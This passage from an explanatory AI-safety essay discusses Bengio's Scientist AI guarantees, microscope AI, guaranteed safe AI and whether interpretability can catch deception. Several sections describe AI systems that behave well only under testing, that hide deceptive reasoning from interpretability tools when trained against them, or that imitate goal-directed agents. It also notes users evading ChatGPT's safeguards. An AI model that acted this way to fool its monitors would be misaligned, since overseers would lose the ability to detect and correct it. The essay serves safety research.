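
$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

For example, if releasing an answer raised the risk from 1% to 2%, the left side would be about 0.7. A dangerous predictor can pass the guardrail only if it underestimates the harm.

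Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit over the whole deployment. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks still have their random starting values. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training

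$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors is at most $C \times R$ in each band, and therefore at most $C \times R$ overall.

The theorem does not show that $C$ or $R$ is small. If training multiplied the share by a billion, the bound in this example would be 1, which rules out nothing. Gross and colleagues' proofs produced a number for each network they studied, but Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice.

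### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that $R$ is small relies on the number of errors a serious harm would need. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

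$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is a poor guide to $R$, because a network's errors tend to occur together. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation could miss it in all 10,000 replies. The share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1%, and none of them would need a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

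$R$ also covers bands with very low loss, which matter most because training ends there. Networks with random parameters almost always predict terribly, so showing that they rarely cause coordinated harm would be little evidence about the tiny minority that are accurate. Researchers also could not find enough accurate networks by random sampling.

The argument for a small $C$ is that nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Researchers could look for such accidents by checking whether the gradients, or anything else that steers training, differ between dangerous and harmless predictors with the same loss.

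### What the safety case assumes

The accuracy and safety arguments rest on several further assumptions:

- Among the theories the system can express, at least one is a correct causal model of the world.
- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The same causal laws govern the past and the future.
- The training loss is zero only for the ideal Bayesian answer, and it gives enough weight to questions about harm.
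- Sentences about facts come to mean what people intend them to mean.
- A predictor that gave the ideal answers would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

The last assumption does not follow from the guardrail's rule, which applies to one answer at a time. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

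The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would infer from the data, not by what happens. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that recommends it counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

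For readers who doubt that $C$ is small, the paper offers a simpler result that doesn't depend on $C$ or $R$. With enough computation, the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones and so become as safe. But the result gives no estimate of how much computation is enough, and every real predictor stops short of the limit.

The paper leaves the main empirical questions open. It states what the program that separates facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it reports no experiments on a trained Scientist AI. It proposes a test in which researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

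### Could a predictor imitate something with goals?

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described an early form of this problem. It treated language models as predictors of text, which people use by supplying the beginning of a document. Suppose a user wants a solution to a hard research problem and gives the model the title page of a paper dated 2040. By then AI systems may write most papers, so the most accurate continuation may be what an AI system would write. If that system had harmful aims, the user might receive a paper with a deliberate flaw, even though the model had no aims of its own. The paper's main remedy was to choose a beginning that makes a human author much more likely.

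The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by having users ask whether a claim is true instead of asking for the next page. It then treats a misleading paper only as a record that someone made certain claims. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop members of the public from asking how an agent would behave, because a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

A harder case is a trained network that develops a goal of its own but still predicts accurately most of the time. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its planning in the explanations or make coordinated errors about harm, which would raise its loss. But the increase could be very small if the errors affected only a few of the training questions, so their argument again depends on such networks being rare.

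### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can also make itself true. If a respected model puts a bank's chance of failure at 5%, depositors may stay calm and 5% may be right. If it says 80%, they may withdraw their money, and then 80% may be right. A self-consistent forecast $q$ satisfies

$$q = P(\text{the bank fails} \mid \text{the model publishes } q)$$

and both numbers do. A predictor that learned to choose between them could influence events without ever being inaccurate.

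Bengio and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a counter moves one step to the right or left each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore drive the counter towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

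Consequence invariance is a symmetry condition that would rule this out. In the example, right and left are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. If $b(z)$ is the forecast at position $z$ minus one half, the condition is

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A predictor that pushes the counter to the right at 5 must push it to the left at −5, so it can't drive the counter towards 10 from both positions. It can still drive the counter towards zero from any position, because zero is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries a situation has. Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to respect these symmetries, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly break some of them.

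The predictor would answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 5%. A separate program would then choose among the self-consistent forecasts by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

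### Theories that nobody can read

*AI and World Models* quotes Bengio as saying that the length of the leading theories limits how much real-world information the Scientist AI can use in training. Theories that long may also be too long for people to check.

The system can show the statements from the generator that an answer relied on, much as a mathematician sketches a proof. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make goals harder to conceal. But the estimator can also answer directly, without giving reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that it may contain knowledge it cannot express in words. Imitative generalisation meets the same obstacle with protein folding. Requiring every prediction to go through readable statements would probably make the system less accurate on such problems, but without that requirement users would have no explanation for some of its best predictions.

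Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem does not require anyone to read the theories. Without that requirement, their argument depends more heavily on dangerous predictors being rare.

### Will it arrive in time?

In an interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin raised the objection that leading AI systems are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio replied that his design need not cost more and that developers can build it in stages. He said it requires changing only the training objective and the way the data are processed.

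Those changes could still be expensive. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, because it was trained on text that mixes facts with claims. A full version would need its own large training run. They suggest adapting an existing model as an experiment, which would be cheaper and might show whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

A related objection is that customers want agents, which carry out tasks, rather than predictors. Bengio now believes that the predictor can become part of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 safety case does not cover such agents, so this claim needs a separate argument.

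The Scientist AI could be useful sooner as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would have to foresee the harm the agents' actions might cause, but it would not have to match all their abilities. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the risks, and a separate layer checks them against preset limits before allowing the installation. The paper also proposes keeping independent verification and operational controls around the predictor, which could catch some of its wrong estimates.

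## Does explainability serve the goals of AI alignment?

AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) propose a second goal, which they call scientific alignment, that AI used in science should serve the aims of science, above all human understanding.

A system can meet one of these goals and fail the other. AlphaFold does what its users intend, but its predictions don't explain why proteins fold. A fully explained model of how a toxin attacks cells would add to scientific understanding, but would also help someone trying to make a more harmful one.

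### Five norms for AI in science

Thais and colleagues list five norms that AI systems for science should meet:

- Traceability: a chain of reasoning connects each claim to the evidence.
- Coherence: results fit established knowledge, or the system flags the conflict.
- Verifiability: people can check the results against nature.
- Calibration: the stated uncertainty is accurate.
- Intelligibility: scientists can find out which factors drive a result, how it would change with different inputs, and where it stops applying.

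AlphaFold does well on verifiability and calibration. Biologists can compare its predictions with crystal structures, and its confidence scores match its average accuracy. People can also check much of its coherence without looking inside the model, for instance by looking for overlapping atoms in its predictions. Thais and colleagues say that an opaque process fails the traceability norm even when its predictions are correct, so AlphaFold fails it. AlphaFold also offers little intelligibility. Explaining the model therefore matters mainly for traceability and intelligibility, two of the five norms.

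Some of the failures that Thais and colleagues describe have little to do with opacity. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, but materials scientists said that most of them could not be made and had no use. Thais and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. GNoME searched for crystals that should be stable in theory, and a complete explanation of the network would not have made those crystals useful. Thais and colleagues also report more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. For such problems they propose "systemic alignment", which means changing peer review, credit and the training of young scientists.

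Explanation looks more promising in a 2025 study by Fear and colleagues, which found that networks trained on physics contain internal representations of concepts that physicists recognise. The researchers could add or remove physical features in a simulation by changing those representations. This shows that the network uses the concepts, which is stronger evidence than finding a label that fits a representation.

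Thais and colleagues limit their argument to fundamental science, which aims at understanding. This limit matters because a doctor looking for a new antibiotic may reasonably care more about whether it works than why.

### Reading a predictor instead of letting it act

In microscope AI, the purpose of the model is explanation. The idea comes from Chris Olah, a pioneer in interpreting neural networks, and his colleagues. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. People would train a predictive model, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. The post contrasts Google Translate, which gives people translations, with an interface that would let them see all the knowledge of language stored in the translation model.

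The knot theorem is a small example of this working. Nobody needed the network to act, and the mathematicians proved that what they had learned from it was true.

The orbit experiments show one way that using a model as a microscope could fail, because the model may predict accurately without containing a general law.

A second problem is making sure that the model is only a predictor. Under the proposal, people would check that it isn't optimising, which means searching for actions that achieve some goal. But a model that predicts a grandmaster's chess moves has to work out which moves are good, which is already a search for the best action. People would need to distinguish a search that serves prediction from one that serves the model's own goal, and it isn't clear that a sharp distinction exists.

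Olah was optimistic that people could read large networks. He expected full reverse-engineering to produce something like computer code, perhaps as long as an operating system, but faithful and understandable. He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak ones use muddled concepts, and he had seen this trend in image classifiers. Beyond about human level, he thought, networks' concepts would become clear but alien. Protein models are less encouraging, since most of the features researchers have found in them still have no name.

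Even Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, which act for themselves. A microscope can't steer a robot or make thousands of small decisions an hour. It would be more competitive for a few large decisions, where a mistake would cost far more than paying people to study the model. Developers with a long lead over their rivals could also use one for a while without falling behind.

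A related proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns enough about people to manipulate them. Nobody would have to understand its answers, and the original version uses interpretability tools only to check that the model's computation stays within those subjects. The proposal's main weakness is that the model couldn't help with alignment research, which involves reasoning about people and AI systems. It could therefore speed up the development of powerful technology without making that technology easier to control.

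By 2026 neither proposal had become the main route to safe AI. AlphaFold resembles a STEM AI, but its developers made it narrow because they wanted to predict protein structures. The most capable systems are general ones trained on human writing. On microscope AI, Neel Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works on problems where it can measure whether interpretability helps. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says the most ambitious version of interpretability that Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead".

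### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes placing the explanation outside the AI system. A world model describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it fails.

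Suppose an AI system designs drugs. The specification might limit how toxic a molecule can be, and the world model would describe what each molecule does in the body. If the verifier proves that a molecule stays within the limit, nobody needs to know how the system designed it. But people have to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to read it. Guaranteed safe AI thus depends on an explanation of the phenomenon, whereas microscope AI depends on an explanation of the trained model itself.

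The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which a plan has $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If the plan is safe according to the model, then

$$P(\text{safe in reality}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

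"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. Co-folding models show why a black box ranks so low, since a verifier that relied on such a model could prove that a drug binds to a site where it cannot fit. The laws of physics alone aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on what human cells contain.

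People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a wide range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever they choose. But the wider the range, the fewer of the system's useful actions can be proven safe.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Proponents reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because the system's own model could be as unreadable as AlphaFold. That model also only has to cover the path to the system's goal, while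 a safety proof has to cover every harmful side effect.

The largest attempt to develop the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. Both its methods and its aims have since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills soon. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, the current director, Nora Ammann, says that £18 million moved from that plan to mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

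ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now starts with cybersecurity. According to its page, it is inviting teams to build security software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. This is a sensible start, because a program's code already describes much of what the program will do. An earlier American project showed that such software can work on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard.

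Scientific modelling is a later target of the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. For fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann says the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model can still be wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy was.

### Can interpretability catch a deceptive system?

Olah mainly hoped that interpretability would let people audit systems, which means inspecting them for dangerous behaviour before anyone uses them. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In one example, the altered network classified any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle.

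A deceptive system would be a harder case, because it might behave well only during testing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

Combining safety checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an internal check misses one deceptive system in five, and so does a behavioural test. If the misses are independent, one deceptive system in 25 gets past both. But if the systems that get past one check usually get past the other, the combined miss rate stays close to one in five. Tools for inspecting a network's internals are worth having even if they are no better than behavioural tests, as long as the two tend to miss different systems.

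Another objection is that interpretability has achieved little for the effort put into it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post, argues that for almost any safety task there is probably a better method that doesn't involve interpretability. Much of the evidence from science fits this view. Researchers found the weaknesses of AlphaFold and GraphCast by sorting their errors, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that changing an input and rerunning the model was more reliable than popular attribution methods.

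Nanda partly agrees, so his team now tests its methods on measurable tasks. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he praises probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a network's internal values, as a boring technique that works. He also warns against cutting investment in the field because he thinks no other method can guarantee honesty either. That is a reason to continue some interpretability research, but to decide how much to spend on it, researchers would need to compare what each method finds for the same money.

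A more fundamental doubt is that knowing a system's parts may not reveal what it will do. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its actual environment. This is probably true for predicting the agent's exact behaviour, but a safety check may only have to rule out certain kinds of behaviour. The post accepts that simplified models might make reliable predictions of limited scope.

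### Does understanding also speed up AI?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks research into how AI systems work could make the danger worse. He expects the inner workings of a large network to be messy. In his view, anyone who makes sense of them to control the system will also see its inefficiencies and mistakes, and can use this knowledge to build a more powerful one. He expects the gains in power to come before the gains in control.

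In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues looked inside the transformer, found a flaw, and used what they had learned to build one that predicted better. Their next change, a shorter context, made the network represent forces more precisely but predict less accurately. These results are a small piece of evidence that understanding a model can help improve its performance, though a more understandable model isn't always a better predictor.

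Olah accepted that his interpretability work might speed up AI. He thought the effect depended on whether engineers who understand their models can build better ones than automated trial and error can. If they can, progress will be faster, but developers will also know much more about what they are building. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up progress much but will still be useful for audits. His reply is reasonable about the size of the effect, but it doesn't answer Soares's point that a company could use an insight to build a stronger system long before anyone knew how to make that system safe.

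### When the explanation becomes the target

Olah also suggested training networks on their explanations as well as their answers, much as teachers give marks for showing the working. The training loss would then have two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. If an interpretability tool detects deceptive reasoning, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ goes up. Training can lower it either by removing the deceptive reasoning or by hiding it from the tool. The loss is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which has happened. Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people inspecting it.

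Scientific alignment carries the same risk. Thais and colleagues propose rewarding AI systems for each sound step of reasoning as well as for the final answer. They list preventing systems from learning to exploit these rewards as an open problem. A model might learn to write steps that reviewers like while reaching its answer in some other way.

A partial remedy is to keep some tools out of training and use them only for checking, as modellers do with test data. This fails if developers keep retraining until the reserved tools also find no problems, because those tools have then become training targets too. Monitoring methods can also become less reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring.

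### From protein predictors to systems that act

Some lessons from scientific predictors apply directly to general systems. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new cases. It concludes that standard tests can't establish the safety of widely used general systems. The orbit networks are a simple example of such differences.

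Explanations of AI systems need testing, just as explanations of scientific models do. A probe that seems to detect deception may instead be detecting a topic or writing style that often goes with it. To check, researchers have to change the internal signal and see whether the deceptive behaviour changes. It is difficult to find examples for which they know the truth. They can check an AlphaFold prediction against a crystal structure, but they have no comparable measurement of what an AI system intends. In the auditing game, researchers know the truth because they planted the fault themselves, but faults that arise naturally may look quite different.

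A good record is much weaker evidence for a system that acts, because people respond to AI systems, whereas storms don't respond to forecasts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. They say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The rule of three supports only a limit of three per million, with 95% confidence.) But other drivers may start to drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and then the old record no longer applies. Some people also attack AI systems. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

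An agent's mistakes may also be impossible to undo, whereas a crystallographer can correct a bad AlphaFold prediction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people cannot set firm limits on the behaviour of opaque systems, and that this keeps AI out of some high-stakes work.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI development today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of understanding in general, but not necessarily of interpreting trained networks. Engineers learned how loads and materials behave, which is closer to a theory of how training shapes networks than to a description of one trained network.

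Developers can experiment on general AI systems more easily than doctors can on patients, because they can run the same system thousands of times from the same starting point and change one detail each time. *Giving AIs safe motivations* stresses how much such a "behavioural science" of AI could achieve, especially if AI systems do much of the work. The method is weaker if the system can detect that it is in an experiment. In that case, a tool that examines the system's internals could reveal something that behavioural tests miss.

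How much people can understand may come to limit how useful explanations are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that AlphaFold has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. "Understanding" may be too strong, given how AlphaFold's successor handled ruined binding sites, but AlphaFold does predict structures that no person could. For sufficiently powerful systems, DeepMind therefore plans to use AI to help with oversight instead of relying on people alone. People would then have to judge the AI overseer partly by its record and partly by explanations they may not be able to check.

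Nobody knows whether such methods will be enough. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. This is one researcher's guess, but the reason for it is that developers have only crude tools for controlling how a trained network behaves in new situations, a problem familiar from the scientific cases.
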